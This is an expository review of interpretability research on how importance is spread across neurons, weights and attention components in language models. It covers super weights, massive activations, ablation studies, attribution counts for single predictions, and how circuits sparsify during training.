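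Dalvi, Durrani and colleagues (2018), in *What Is One Grain of Sand in the Desert?*, found large effects when they removed groups of neurons from translation models based on LSTMs, an older architecture. They used "neuron" to mean one dimension of the model's hidden state. They trained three models on different data and ranked each neuron by how closely its activity matched that of some neuron in another model. They reasoned that separately trained models would all learn whatever was essential for the task.

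Setting the top 50 neurons (2.5 percent) to zero lowered translation quality by 15 to 20 points on BLEU, a 100-point scale that measures overlap with human translations. Removing the bottom 50 lowered it by 0.5 points. Rankings based on a single model, such as ranking neurons by variance, shared less than 10 percent of their top 50 neurons with this ranking, and removing their top neurons did less damage. The experiment measured the combined effect of each group, so it shows a large gap between the two ends of the ranking but not the shape of the distribution.

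Dalvi and colleagues also trained classifiers to recognize grammatical and semantic categories from the neurons' activations. The classifiers relied mainly on a couple of neurons to recognize names of months, but on several dozen to recognize nouns and verbs, so importance can be more concentrated for some categories than for others. Some neurons responded to several related categories, such as all forms of adjectives, and others to only one.

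In *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026) compared neurons across 46 tasks in six models with 24 to 123 billion parameters. The tasks covered language and formal, physical and social reasoning. For each task they used pairs of prompts that differ in a detail that changes the answer, such as "86 + 15" and "86 + 16". They scored every MLP neuron by attribution patching, kept the top 0.1 percent (1,311 to 2,523 neurons, depending on the model), and measured the overlap between tasks as the number of shared neurons divided by the number in either set.

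The average overlap was 12.9 percent for tasks in the same domain and 3.0 percent for tasks in different domains. This means that two tasks share about 23 percent of their top neurons within a domain and about 6 percent across domains. Two random selections of this size from the whole model would have an overlap of only 0.05 percent, far less than even tasks from different domains. This may be partly because the top neurons for all four domains are concentrated in the same middle and late layers.

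To test whether the neurons were necessary, Han and colleagues replaced the activations of the top neurons for one task while the model performed another. The replacement values came from the prompt with the other answer. Accuracy fell by an average of 25.9 points when the two tasks belonged to the same domain and 2.5 points when they did not. The separation was clearest for language, where accuracy fell by 20.4 and 0.5 points. For social reasoning, it fell by 7.9 and 2.0 points, a difference that was not statistically significant.

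The size of these effects depends heavily on the replacement activations, because those from the other prompt push the model toward the wrong answer. In Qwen2.5-32B, the drop within formal reasoning was 32.9 points with activations from the other prompt but only 8.0 points when Han and colleagues used mean activations. The difference between domains appeared with both methods.

The most specialized neurons are also among the highest-scoring ones. The table shows what happened in Qwen2.5-32B when Han and colleagues replaced more neurons.

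| Neurons replaced | Fall in accuracy, same domain | Fall in accuracy, other domains |
|---|---|---|
| Top 0.05% | 15.0 points | 1.2 points |
| Top 0.1% | 18.3 points | 2.0 points |
| Top 1% | 29.0 points | 6.2 points |
| Top 5% | 43.0 points | 16.6 points |

With 100 times as many neurons, the damage within a domain nearly tripled, while the damage to other domains grew fourteenfold. The slow growth within a domain suggests that importance is concentrated in the top-ranked neurons, although some slowing is expected because accuracy can't keep falling at a constant rate. The faster growth in other domains suggests that lower-ranked neurons are more widely shared.

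The separation between domains may depend on which tasks a model can do. When Han and colleagues ran the same analysis on GPT-2 small, which fails most of the reasoning tasks, only the language tasks were clearly separate from the others. The GPT-2 and Pythia models in the rare-token papers are also much smaller than the six main models, so their neurons may be organized differently.

These comparisons could also miss neurons that every task needs, if their activations barely differ between the two prompts in a pair.

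## Why can removing a handful of neurons or weights break a model?

Setting a few numbers inside a language model to zero can make it produce gibberish. In *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs*, Qin, Yu and colleagues (2025) searched 21 models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters for small sets of "neurons" whose removal has this effect. Removing three was enough in six of the models, including the largest. Across all 21 models, the median number needed was five and the maximum was 45.

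### Three "neurons" in 1.1 billion

Qin and colleagues began the search by adding random noise to the embeddings of a 30-token passage. They repeated this 100 times and ranked neurons by the average absolute change in their activation. They then set the top-ranked neurons to zero one after another, without restoring any, until perplexity on the passage reached ten times its original value. The table shows the resulting perplexity on a larger collection of Wikipedia text.

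| Model | Neurons set to zero | Perplexity before | Perplexity after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-7B | 3 | 10.0 | 6 × 10²¹ |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 7 | 5.4 | 3.9 million |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 3 | 10.2 | 22,400 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 45 | 7.4 | 101 |

The rise in perplexity of up to 20 orders of magnitude reported in the paper's abstract occurred in Gemma-7B. In Qwen2.5-72B, the 72-billion-parameter model the abstract also mentions, perplexity rose about 2,200-fold, which was still enough to bring the model's score to zero on all seven benchmarks.

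A model that gave every token the same probability would have a perplexity equal to the size of its vocabulary, a few hundred thousand at most. Gemma's perplexity of 10²¹ means that the damaged model was confidently wrong, and the extra orders of magnitude don't mean that its three neurons contributed more. In Qwen2.5-32B, setting even 1,000 neurons to zero raised perplexity less than a hundredfold, which barely counts as a collapse. The search stops at a tenfold rise, so it can report a critical set for both models.

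Most of these "neurons" are not neurons in the usual sense. They are outputs of the down-projection, the last matrix ($W_2$) of an MLP block:

$$y_j = \sum_k W_{jk}\, a_k$$

Here $a_k$ is the activation of neuron $k$, and $y_j$ is the number that the block adds to channel $j$ of the residual stream. Every neuron in the layer may contribute to $y_j$, so setting it to zero removes one channel of the whole block's output. The paper doesn't explain how it counts 1.1 billion neurons in the largest model. The figures from Han and colleagues in the previous section imply that models with 24 to 123 billion parameters have between 1.3 and 2.5 million MLP neurons. "Three in 1.1 billion" therefore makes the critical set look several hundred times rarer than a count of ordinary neurons would.

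The channels can also compensate for one another. In Llama-3.2-1B, which has four critical channels, removing any one raised perplexity from 17.9 to at most 18.5, and removing any three raised it to at most 24.9. Removing all four raised it to 1.6 million. This increased the loss by about 125 times the sum of the four separate effects. Ablating the channels one at a time would therefore make each seem nearly useless.

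### From one weight to every position

Such channels may get their influence from a few individual weights. In *The Super Weight in Large Language Models* (2024), Yu, Wang and colleagues set a single weight in Llama-7B to zero. Average accuracy on seven tests fell from 70.1 to 35.1 percent, close to guessing, and perplexity on Wikipedia text rose from 5.7 to 1,211. When they kept this "super weight" and removed the 7,000 largest other weights, perplexity rose only to 6.1. Most of the models they examined had at most three super weights, and none had more than six.

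The super weight connects neuron 7003 to channel 3968 in an early MLP block. The neuron's activation is unusually large at one token, and the super weight amplifies it. Their product dominates the sum above, so $y_{3968} \approx W_{3968,\,7003}\, a_{7003}$, and the block adds a very large value to the residual stream.

Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) described these huge numbers in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, but did not trace them to single weights. In LLaMA2-7B, they found at most four among the roughly 40,000 values in the residual stream for a short sentence. The largest was about 2,600, and the median was 0.2. The huge values always appeared in channels 1415 and 2533, at the first token and at the first period or line break. The super weight that Yu and colleagues later found in LLaMA2-7B writes to channel 2533. The two papers also report the same channel in LLaMA2-13B.

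Massive activations persist across layers because each layer adds its output to the residual stream, which keeps what earlier layers wrote. In LLaMA2-7B, they appear in the second layer and remain almost constant until layer 30. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* identifies one layer where they emerge in models from several families, and attributes them to the combined effect of that layer's normalization and feed-forward weights. *Demystifying Singular Defects in Large Language Models* (Wang et al., 2025) explains their sudden decay near the end of the network by negative eigenvalues, which make a late layer add a negative multiple of the large vector and cancel it.

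Later layers rescale the residual stream before using it, which turns a huge value into a nearly constant input. Suppose a token's vector has 4,096 entries, two of them 2,600 and 1,500 and the rest about 0.2. Normalization divides the vector by its root mean square, about 47, which shrinks the ordinary entries to about 0.004. The two large entries then dominate, so the vector is almost the same whatever the text. *Anatomy of Massive Activations and Attention Sinks* therefore describes massive activations as implicit parameters of the model.

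Attention heads come to rely on this fixed vector. A head's attention weights must add up to 1, so a head with nothing useful to copy still has to attend to something. Sun and colleagues found that from the third layer of LLaMA2-7B onward, most attention goes to the tokens with massive activations, which are the attention sinks described earlier. These tokens add a nearly constant vector to the heads' outputs.

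If the massive activation disappears, later layers receive a different representation of the sink token, and heads at every later position may spread their attention differently. The errors then pass into all the layers that follow. When Yu and colleagues gave Llama-7B the prompt "Summer is hot. Winter is", it predicted "cold" with a probability of 81.4 percent. Without the super weight, its top prediction was "the", at 9.0 percent.

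It is still uncertain how much of the damage comes from disrupting the attention sinks. *Anatomy of Massive Activations and Attention Sinks* reports that massive activations and attention sinks no longer occur together when designers change where the model applies normalization, and that the two serve related but distinct functions. *Towards Understanding Massive Activations in Attention Sink Mechanism* also questions whether massive activations are the main cause of sinks, and argues that both limit how much attention mixes information between tokens.

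Qin and colleagues argue that their critical neurons are not merely neurons with unusually large values, because the collapse was the same at three levels of numerical precision. That test rules out rounding errors as the cause, but large values could still be responsible. Their search method tends to select neurons with large values, since it ranks them by the absolute size of their response to noise.

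### Four channels, or a thousand

The location of the critical channels in a vision-language model fits this mechanism closely. *Sparse Neuron Ablation Triggers Catastrophic Collapse of the Language Core* (Lu, Tang and Cavallaro, 2026) studied LLaVA-1.5-7b and InstructBLIP-vicuna-7b, which answer questions about images by passing image features to a language model. In LLaVA, setting four down-projection outputs to zero caused collapse for all ten kinds of object tested. Two of these outputs were in the second layer and two were in the second-to-last.

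LLaVA's language model is based on LLaMA2-7B, where massive activations occupy two channels, appear in the second layer and fade after layer 30 of 32. So the four critical outputs are probably those that write the two large values and those that later cancel them.

Lu and colleagues also set outputs of the gate projection to zero, which switches off individual neurons in the usual sense. Switching off five was enough to break LLaVA, again at both ends of the model. Breaking InstructBLIP took between 1,200 and 10,600, depending on the object in the picture. The searches differed, so these counts don't establish that InstructBLIP is hundreds of times more robust. Lu and colleagues ranked LLaVA's neurons by the size of their activation and InstructBLIP's by activation multiplied by gradient, and they tested InstructBLIP in steps of 100.

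InstructBLIP's language model is a fine-tuned version of Llama-7B, which removing a single weight can break. Yu and colleagues found that instruction tuning left super weights in the same places in the models they checked. InstructBLIP may therefore be just as fragile, and the gradient-based ranking may place its critical neurons too low. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that their method finds a set of neurons sufficient for collapse, but not necessarily the smallest one.

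The damage was specific to the language model. Masking 17 to 30 percent of LLaVA's vision encoder made the model's descriptions unrelated to the image, but perplexity stayed within a few times its original value.

Mixture-of-experts models, such as Mixtral 8x7B, may have a similar weak point in a few of their experts. *Unveiling Super Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Large Language Models* reports that many open models contain a very small group of experts that are pivotal in the forward pass. Mixtral has massive activations of up to about 7,000. But removing an expert deletes thousands of neurons, so this experiment alone can't separate the effect of losing a large constant from the effect of losing everything else the expert computes.

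### Replacing the large values with a constant

Sun and colleagues tested whether the model needs the information in massive activations or only their presence. They set the activations, at the layer where these first appear, either to zero or to their average over 100 other texts. Accuracy in the table is the mean over five tests.

| Massive activations | LLaMA2-7B perplexity | LLaMA2-7B accuracy | LLaMA2-13B perplexity | LLaMA2-13B accuracy |
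|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 5.47 | 68.95% | 4.88 | 71.94% |
| Set to zero | Infinite | 36.75% | 5,729 | 37.50% |
| Set to their average | 5.47 | 68.94% | 4.88 | 71.92% |

Both models worked as well with the averages in place as before, even though the largest value in LLaMA2-7B normally varies by about 6 percent from text to text. Zero ablation would therefore rank these activations at the top and mean ablation near the bottom. This is an extreme case of the disagreement that Li and Janson measured for heads and MLP blocks.

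No comparable test exists for the critical neurons of Qin and colleagues, but they did multiply the neurons' activations by different factors. In Llama-3.3-70B, halving the activations raised perplexity only from 5.5 to 6.1, whereas reducing them to 30 percent raised it to 2,194 and removing them raised it to 3.9 million. Reversing their sign gave a perplexity of 25.8. If these neurons carried detailed information about the text, we would expect reversal to be at least as harmful as removal. The result makes more sense if the model mainly depends on the activations being large in magnitude, since a large negative value also makes the rest of the vector negligible after normalization.

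The evidence for super weights is less clear. Yu and colleagues removed the super weight from Llama-7B and manually restored the massive activation. This raised average accuracy from 35.1 to 50.1 percent, recovering about 42 percent of the lost accuracy. Two of the seven test scores returned exactly to their original values and the other five only partly recovered, so the table may contain a copying error. Without those two, the recovery is about 31 percent. Perplexity improved even less, from 1,211 to 721, which reverses about a tenth of the rise in cross-entropy loss.

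So the super weight does more than create one large constant. It also multiplies the activation of neuron 7003 at every other token, and restoring a single value doesn't restore those products. They could carry information about the text, or they could be smaller constants. Replacing each product with its average would help determine which.

### Large weights that don't matter

The size of a weight or activation is not enough to identify a critical part. *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training* (2026) confirmed that OLMo-1B and OLMo-7B depend on super weights, but found that removing the largest weights from Qwen2.5-1.5B and Gemma-2-9B-it did no harm, even though Qwen2.5-1.5B has larger top weights than OLMo-1B. Qwen2.5-1.5B may still depend on a few other components, because Qin and colleagues raised the perplexity of its instruction-tuned version from 12 to 401 by removing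 eleven neurons.

Some models also tolerate the loss of their massive activations. *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs* (2025) found that suppressing them was often harmless in models without gated linear units, a design in which each neuron's activation is the product of two signals. Suppression did not affect Falcon-2-11B and did only moderate damage to Falcon-7B. The analysis found no clear indicator of which massive activations are critical.

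Image classifiers take little compute to retrain, so researchers can also test whether they recover from the damage. In *Are the High-Weight Neurons the Important Ones in Image Classification Neural Networks?*, Chen, Yin and colleagues (2026) used "neuron" to mean a single weight. They sorted the weights of three networks by absolute size, set one tenth of them to zero, and retrained the rest for 20 epochs while holding that tenth at zero. ResNet-18 and ResNet-50 recovered from losing any tenth except the largest, which left them near 10 percent accuracy on CIFAR-10, the level expected by chance with ten classes.

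Chen and colleagues then divided the largest tenth of the weights into narrower bands. Removing a band around the top 0.1 percent did lasting damage, but the networks recovered almost fully from the loss of the other bands. In ResNet-18, 0.1 percent is still about 11,000 weights, many more than it takes to break a language model.

A missing constant probably can't explain this damage, since retraining could restore it. A simpler explanation may be that the ranking included the scale factors of batch normalization. These start at 1 and are usually far larger than other weights, so they would fill much of the critical band. ResNet-50 has 26,560 of them, about 0.1 percent of its weights, and holding one at zero permanently disables a whole channel. LeNet, the third network, has no batch normalization in its standard form, and it stayed above chance. Chen and colleagues also report no variance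 estimates or significance tests, and note that part of the damage may reflect lost capacity.

The comparison of individual weights is consistent with the language-model results. At most about 25 percent of the largest tenth of weights were also in the tenth whose removal hurt accuracy most, compared with 10 percent expected by chance. The ranking by accuracy loss is noisy for the larger networks, where removing one weight hardly changes accuracy.

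### Does this count as most of the work?

A part can be indispensable while contributing little to the result, and the replacement test shows that this is true of massive activations. A number that is the same for every text can't help a model choose between "Paris" and "Rome". A massive activation at the first token also isn't in the sum that produces a prediction 50 tokens later. It affects that prediction only through attention, and its effect there is nearly constant.

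One could argue that the constant deserves a large share of the credit, because the rest of the model doesn't work without it. The Shapley value would give the constant half, because it splits credit equally between two parts when neither works without the other. But the constant's score falls to 0 if we remove a part by replacing it with its average instead of with zero.

The second definition is better for explaining how a model answers a question, because it counts only what varies with the question. The constant could also be stored elsewhere in the model. When Sun and colleagues trained models with extra key and value vectors that served as explicit constants for attention, massive activations did not develop.

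The first definition is the right one for compressing a model, because rounding or deleting a super weight can damage the model's performance. Yu and colleagues found that storing a few such values precisely made simple rounding competitive with more elaborate methods of reducing numerical precision.

Massive activations don't look like the upper end of a power law either. In LLaMA2-7B, magnitude falls 57-fold from the largest activation to the tenth largest, but only about fourfold from the tenth to the hundredth. A power law would give the same ratio both times. LLaMA2-13B and Mixtral show the same break. These figures measure activation size rather than importance, but zero-ablation scores may have a similar gap. If so, a single power law fitted across the gap would describe neither the few constants nor the many ordinary components.

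## How many components does a single prediction need?

Massive activations hardly vary between texts, so the choice of each word must depend on other components. In *Through the Looking Glass*, Mark Oskin trained a model with the architecture of GPT-2 small and looked for the components responsible for single predictions. At the median, 53 components add up to 90 percent of the predicted token's logit, removing 13 changes the prediction, and 8 are enough to produce it when all the others at that position are set to zero. All three numbers depend on the method, and the 53 becomes 23,971 if the 90 percent is measured against a different total.

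### Fifty-three components or 24,000

Oskin divided attention heads into smaller parts. Each head has 64 channels, and a channel, like a neuron, is one number multiplied by a fixed output vector. With 36,864 neurons and 9,216 channels, the model has 46,080 components. Component $u$ contributes

$$\kappa_u = a_u \left\langle c_u,\ \frac{\gamma \odot (U_t - \bar U)}{\rho} \right\rangle, \qquad \sum_u \kappa_u = N$$

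to the logit of token $t$. This is the direct effect defined earlier, with the output split into an activation $a_u$ and a fixed vector $c_u$. The formula also subtracts the average unembedding vector $\bar U$ from the token's own vector $U_t$, and includes the learned scale $\gamma$ of the final normalization layer, which divides by $\rho$, the size of the residual stream. The net total $N$ leaves out what the embeddings contribute.

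The counts below are medians over 115 predictions, each of them the model's most probable token with a probability of at least 0.3.

| Total | Components needed for 90 percent | Share of all components |
|---|---|---|
| Net | 53 | 0.12% |
| Positive contributions only | 11,974 | 26% |
| Absolute values | 23,971 | 52% |

The three totals differ as they did in the earlier toy example, but by much more. Contributions against the predicted token add up to about 20 times the net total, so those in favor add up to about 21 times. The 53 components that make up "90 percent of the prediction" therefore provide only about 4 percent of the total in favor of the token.

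The count depends much less on the 90 percent threshold than on the choice of total. Lowering the threshold to 80 percent reduces the net count by about a fifth, and raising it to 99 percent increases the count by about as much, because the running sum passes the net total soon after reaching 90 percent. Counting whole heads instead of channels lowers the median from 53 to 24. The count is smaller for more confident predictions, so including less confident ones would raise it.

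These counts also help identify the shape of the distribution. If half of the components push toward the token, about 52 percent of that half account for 90 percent of the positive total, and the top 53 components contribute 4.3 percent of it. The table compares these figures with three distributions. The lognormal is fitted to the 52 percent figure and the power law to the 4.3 percent figure.

| Distribution of positive contributions | Share needed for 90 percent | Held by the top 53 |
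|---|---|---|
| Measured | 52% | 4.3% |
| Exponential | 59% | 1.6% |
| Lognormal | 52% | 5.4% |
| Power law | 82% | 4.3% |

The largest contributions are too large for an exponential distribution. A power law covering all the positive contributions would need far more components to reach 90 percent, so it doesn't fit either. A lognormal comes closest, although a power law could still describe the top of the ranking. The comparison is rough because it combines medians from different predictions and pools all twelve layers. Differences between layers could account for part of the tail.

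### Removing components until the prediction changes

For each prediction, Oskin also removed the top component, then the top two, and so on, rerunning the model each time until it predicted a different token. The median number removed was 13. Removing the same number of components at random changed at most 5 percent of predictions.

Removing all 13 components changes the prediction, but removing any one of them might not, and a smaller group chosen differently might be enough to change it. The number also depends on how strongly the model favored its prediction over the second most likely one, since a smaller gap takes fewer removals to reverse.

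In a check on 39 predictions, 14 did not change even when every component in the set that made up 90 percent of the net total was removed. The median of 13 excludes such predictions, and including them would raise it. In 28 percent of the predictions that did change, removing more components restored the original token. The procedure therefore has to try every group size in order, because a binary search, though faster, could miss the smallest group that changes the prediction.

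Removing components also lowered the logit by less than their contributions would suggest. When Oskin removed the top 4, 16 or 64 components, the logit fell by 42, 50 and 47 percent of their combined contribution, respectively, and self-repair made up the rest.

The contributions still give a fair idea of which single components matter. A component's share of the total correlated at 0.60 with the damage from deleting it. The damage was about a third of a logit for components with less than 5 percent of the total and over two logits for those with more than 15 percent.

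### Keeping eight and zeroing the rest

To find a sufficient set, Oskin kept a few components at the position of the prediction and set all the other neurons and attention channels there to zero. The components that remained recomputed their activations from whatever input was left. The search for a small set has three steps:

1. Start with the components whose removal changed the prediction. If there is no such group, start with the set that makes up 90 percent of the net total.
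2. If the model doesn't predict the original token, find the kept component that has lost the most output and add back the components that supply its input. Repeat until the original token returns.
3. Remove every component that the set can do without.

Oskin began with 150 predictions and excluded the 12 percent in which the model produced the right token from the token embedding alone. The search succeeded on 115 of the remaining 132 or so, with a median of eight components. Eight random components never produced the token, and the eight with the largest contributions did so in only 7 percent of cases. The largest contributors often fail on their own because the components that activate them have been removed.

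In one example, a text about the footballer Franck Ribéry ends in "then you just", and the model predicts "have" with a probability of 0.33. Reaching 90 percent of the net total takes 42 components, and 18 are enough to produce the token on their own, but removing a single component changes the prediction. Seven of the 18 are attention channels, which supply all the information from earlier in the text.

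The sets also depend on their context. When Oskin kept a set at a position in a different text, the model produced the original token only 7 percent of the time. Keeping more components didn't guarantee success, since the failed searches built sets of 489 components on average without recovering the token.

The main weakness is that the search tests many sets against the known token, whereas each random control is a single try. There are about 5 × 10³² ways to choose eight components from 46,080, so even if only one set in a trillion worked, about 5 × 10²⁰ sets would be sufficient. A fairer control would search for a set that produces the runner-up token instead. If such sets were just as small, the number eight would reflect the search more than how the model made its prediction.

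A prediction can have more than one sufficient set. When the search started from random components, it succeeded almost as often and found sets of the same median size, six in this sample. The overlap between the two results, measured as shared components divided by all components in either set, was 0.31, or about three shared components for two sets of six. Random sets would have an overlap of 0.0004, so the search does return to certain components. But a fifth of the pairs shared no components, so a component in one sufficient set can be unnecessary in another.

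Setting nearly everything to zero also puts the model in a state it never encountered in training. To test whether this matters, Oskin fitted a linear map to predict each layer's output from its input, then replaced the removed components with its predictions. A simpler search then needed a median of 18 components, compared with 16 when the rest were set to zero. The result therefore doesn't depend entirely on zeroing, but this comparison excluded the quarter of predictions for which the linear map alone was enough.

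Even a genuine set of eight components performs only the last part of the computation. The model still runs all its components at every earlier position, and the attention channels in the set read the results. Oskin traced inputs backward at the final position alone and reached 736 components, or 1.6 percent of the model. That count still omits whatever produced the information that attention brought in from earlier positions.

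In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) found sets of similar size in a five-layer model designed so that only eight neurons per layer can be active at a time. For 14 of 15 predictions, 50 or fewer neurons were enough to give the predicted token at least 95 percent of its original probability, and the median was 12. This test is stricter than Oskin's, which requires only that the token remain the most probable one. In one case, 11 neurons were enough to predict "eat", but removing them still left the token with 20 percent of its original probability, so the other neurons could partly replace them.

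### Background traffic or hidden work?

A single prediction may rest on 53 components or on thousands, depending on what the opposing contributions do. Oskin argues that these contributions are mostly a by-product of moving and organizing information inside the model, and that it is right to let them cancel in the net total.

One test used 100 pairs of positions where the text ends in the same four tokens but the model confidently predicts different next tokens. Contributions against the losing token were 0.96 times those in favor, compared with 0.97 for another plausible token and 1.02 for a random one. This is evidence that the model doesn't actively suppress the losing token, since suppression should make the opposition unusually strong. About three quarters of the total on both sides was constant, meaning each component contributed it at every position.

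The opposing components don't seem to be storing information for later tokens either. Oskin compared keeping only the components that make up most of the net total with keeping a random set of the same size. The first did about a quarter as much damage to the current prediction, but almost the same damage to predictions of the next 512 tokens.

However, opposition that isn't aimed at a particular token can still be part of a necessary computation. When Oskin kept only the components in the net count, a third of predictions survived if the other components' outputs were replaced with zeros, but only 5 percent survived if they were replaced with their averages. If those components did the same thing in every text, their averages should have been adequate replacements. The linear map works better because its output depends on the current text, so much of what the other components do may be simple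 even though it varies between texts.

Some components also oppose a prediction only on a specific task. For example, some attention heads in GPT-2 models suppress the correct name during name completion. The net total includes their negative effect on the logit but leaves them out of the count of components behind the prediction.

Yu and Ananiadou (2023), in *Neuron-Level Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models*, provide independent evidence that contributions oppose each other. They tested GPT2-large and Llama-7B on factual questions, used several scores to choose ten neurons for each question, and set those neurons to zero. The table shows the average probability of the right answer.

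| Ten neurons chosen by | GPT2-large | Llama-7B |
|---|---|---|
| No neurons removed | 7.1% | 21.5% |
| Increase in the answer's log probability | 3.4% | 9.2% |
| Length of output vector | 7.1% | 21.3% |
| Size of activation | 8.6% | 22.9% |

In GPT2-large, which has about 184,000 neurons, and Llama-7B, which has about 352,000, removing the ten most helpful neurons more than halved the probability of the right answer. Removing the ten most active neurons raised it slightly. Yu and Ananiadou suggest that highly active neurons may support competing answers. If so, some of the opposition to the right answer comes from support for other answers, but ten neurons are too few to show how much.

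Oskin's removal experiments show that ranking components by signed contribution identifies ones that affect the prediction. They can't settle which total to use, because the net count and the positive count use the same ranking and differ only in where they cut it off.

The net count can also make a prediction look far more concentrated than it is when a few components contribute large, nearly constant values. In one of Oskin's five successfully trained copies of the model, four attention channels in an early layer wrote almost the same large values at every position. The net count fell to one or two components, although this copy's predictions were as confident as those of the others. Subtracting each component's average contribution raised the count to 94.

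Even with the correction, the net total doesn't measure each component's relative importance, because the smaller contributions can still matter when they cancel. The size of the total is also unrelated to the shape of the tail of either the positive or the negative contributions.

### Do examples of one task use the same components?

A small set of components that explains one prediction would be more useful if it also explained similar predictions. Earlier work on attention heads provides some evidence that this can happen. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) cites a test by Nainani and colleagues in which the model reused the name-completion circuit for altered prompts, with some additional connections.

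In the experiments by Li and Subramani described earlier, the components that recurred in at least half of a task's examples covered most of a typical example's top heads and MLP blocks but few of its top neurons. When components had to recur in at least 85 percent of examples, average coverage for heads and blocks was 60.8 percent, and when they had to recur in every example, it was 38.5 percent. For neurons, coverage was already near zero at the 85 percent threshold.

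A task may need a shared core of neurons even though most of the high-scoring neurons change from one example to the next. Removing the shared neurons reduced the model's accuracy more than removing a random set of the same size did, by about 51 percent of the original accuracy. Name completion was an exception, since removing its shared neurons did no harm.

The overlap figures depend on the scoring method. Two attribution methods applied to the same task produced circuits of heads and blocks with an overlap of 0.23, measured as in Oskin's comparison. Circuits that the main method found for two different tasks had an overlap of 0.56. Changing the method therefore changed the selected components more than changing the task did.

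We also can't tell from the low overlap for neurons whether the very strongest ones recur. Li and Subramani selected the top tenth, which is more than 20,000 neurons per example. Many of these have scores close to the cut-off, so a little noise can move them in or out of the selection. The 53 components in Oskin's count are a much smaller group, which could be more or less stable.

In Oskin's model, 65 percent of components were among the 20 largest contributors to at least one of 1.5 million predictions on general text. If all components had been equally likely to reach the top 20, each would have done so about 650 times. Instead, 35 percent never did, and 11 percent did so between 1 and 19 times. Most of these rarely selected components were in early layers, which contribute less directly to the logit. So the top contributors change from one prediction to the next, but some components are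 among them far more often than others.

This makes average scores for neurons hard to interpret. A neuron that raises the logit by 5 in one example out of 100 has the same average as one that raises it by 0.05 in every example. The tail of the average scores may therefore reflect how often neurons act as well as how strongly. The ranking by Liu and colleagues averages each neuron's effect over many rare tokens, so a power law in that ranking wouldn't imply one within any single prediction. Averages for heads and MLP blocks are more representative of single examples, because mostly the same components matter from one example to the next.

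## How does training make importance uneven?

A network starts training with random weights, so any early differences in importance between its components are accidental. Researchers study how larger differences develop by using checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved during training. Most of these studies identify or count the important components for one task. The rare-token work by Liu and colleagues comes closest to following the whole distribution of importance.

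### The top neurons pull away

Liu and colleagues repeated their ranking of neurons in the last MLP layer at several checkpoints of Pythia-410M. At each checkpoint they measured $\delta(r)$, which is how far the neuron at rank $r$ lies above the line fitted to the middle of the ranking.

Early in training, $\delta$ was close to 0 for roughly the top 55 neurons. Later the top four or five rose above the line, and late in training about the top 20 did. The rise was gradual and largest for the highest-ranked neurons. Over the same period, most neurons' effects became concentrated near zero while a tail of large effects grew.

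These results suggest that influence on rare tokens became more uneven, but $\delta$ measures only the gap between the top neurons and those just below them. The paper fits a separate line to each checkpoint but doesn't report how the slope $\kappa$ changed. If the line became flatter, the top neurons could rise above it while influence as a whole became more even. The close early fit isn't evidence of a power law, since 55 ranks from almost any smooth distribution look nearly straight. An appendix reports a similar development in GPT-2 models but describes their plateau as neurons with uniformly low influence, which contradicts the main text.

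Liu and colleagues also suggest that the neurons emerge through a phase transition, like those physicists study in magnets and fluids. In a second-order phase transition, the first derivative of the free energy with respect to temperature is continuous, but the second derivative jumps. Similarly, where the straight stretch of the rank plot meets the rapid decay, the slope is continuous but its rate of change jumps.

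However, this jump occurs along the ranking at a single checkpoint, not at a moment in training. It could also come from their method of estimating the slope, which compares scores one unit apart on the logarithmic rank axis. Suppose the true slope jumps from −1 to −3 at a log rank of 6. The estimate would start to change at 5 and reach −3 at 6, so it would look continuous with a sudden bend even though the true slope jumped. A sudden change in a measure of concentration at a particular training step would be better evidence of a phase transition, especially if the change were sharper in larger models. Liu and colleagues instead describe the plateau as developing progressively.

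### Circuits that change after the model has learned the task

Yao, Boguraev and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*, measured concentration more directly for one task, choosing between "is" and "are" after phrases such as "The keys to the cabinet". They followed Pythia-1b and ten copies of Pythia-410m, each trained from a different random seed. At each checkpoint they ranked the neurons at the subject by attribution and estimated

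$$k_{50} = \min\{k : \text{Nec}_k \ge 50\% \text{ and } \text{Suff}_k \ge 50\%\}$$

Here $\text{Nec}_k$ is the share of the model's preference for the right verb that disappears after replacing the activations of the top $k$ neurons with averages. $\text{Suff}_k$ is how far the preference moves toward the other verb when these neurons' activations come from the matching sentence with "key" instead of "keys".

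The models learned the task in the first 2,000 of their 143,000 training steps. By then, the median accuracy of the Pythia-410m copies was 96.9 percent. Performance changed little afterward, but $k_{50}$ usually kept falling, though not steadily, until about halfway through training. In Pythia-1b, for example, which has 131,072 neurons, $k_{50}$ was 42 at step 8,000, 21 at step 18,000 and 41 at step 50,000. These values are approximate because Yao and colleagues tested only powers of two and interpolated between them. In two copies of Pythia-410m, $k_{50}$ rose sharply when the loss spiked.

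The neurons were fairly stable. All 21 neurons from step 18,000 were among the 42 from step 8,000, and 18 were still in the final set. The attention heads changed more. In Pythia-1b, two heads in the last layer initially carried almost all the information about whether the subject was singular or plural, but by step 18,000 a head in an earlier layer had become the most important. Many of the neurons that had worked through one of the original two heads now worked through the new one. None of the eleven models had the same top three heads at step 2,000 and at the end of training.

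By the end of training, a circuit of one attention head and 18 neurons accounted for most of Pythia-1b's preference for the right verb. Replacing their activations with averages removed 78 percent of that preference, compared with 83 percent when the same was done to that head and all of the roughly 115,000 neurons in the layers under study. Yao and colleagues built this circuit partly by hand, so a smaller or better one may exist. The result is strong evidence that importance is concentrated for one grammatical task, but it doesn't establish the shape of the distribution's tail.

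Earlier, *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (Tigges, Hanna and colleagues, 2024) tracked circuits of attention heads and whole MLP blocks through the 300 billion tokens of Pythia's training. The study covered four tasks, including verb agreement and name completion, in models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters. At each checkpoint, the researchers looked for the smallest circuit that kept 80 percent of the model's performance. Some circuits stayed about the same size while others fluctuated considerably, with no clear pattern by model or task.

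This is consistent with the decline in $k_{50}$, because a circuit made of whole blocks doesn't show changes inside a block. If the number of relevant neurons in a block fell from 500 to 10, the block would still count as one component.

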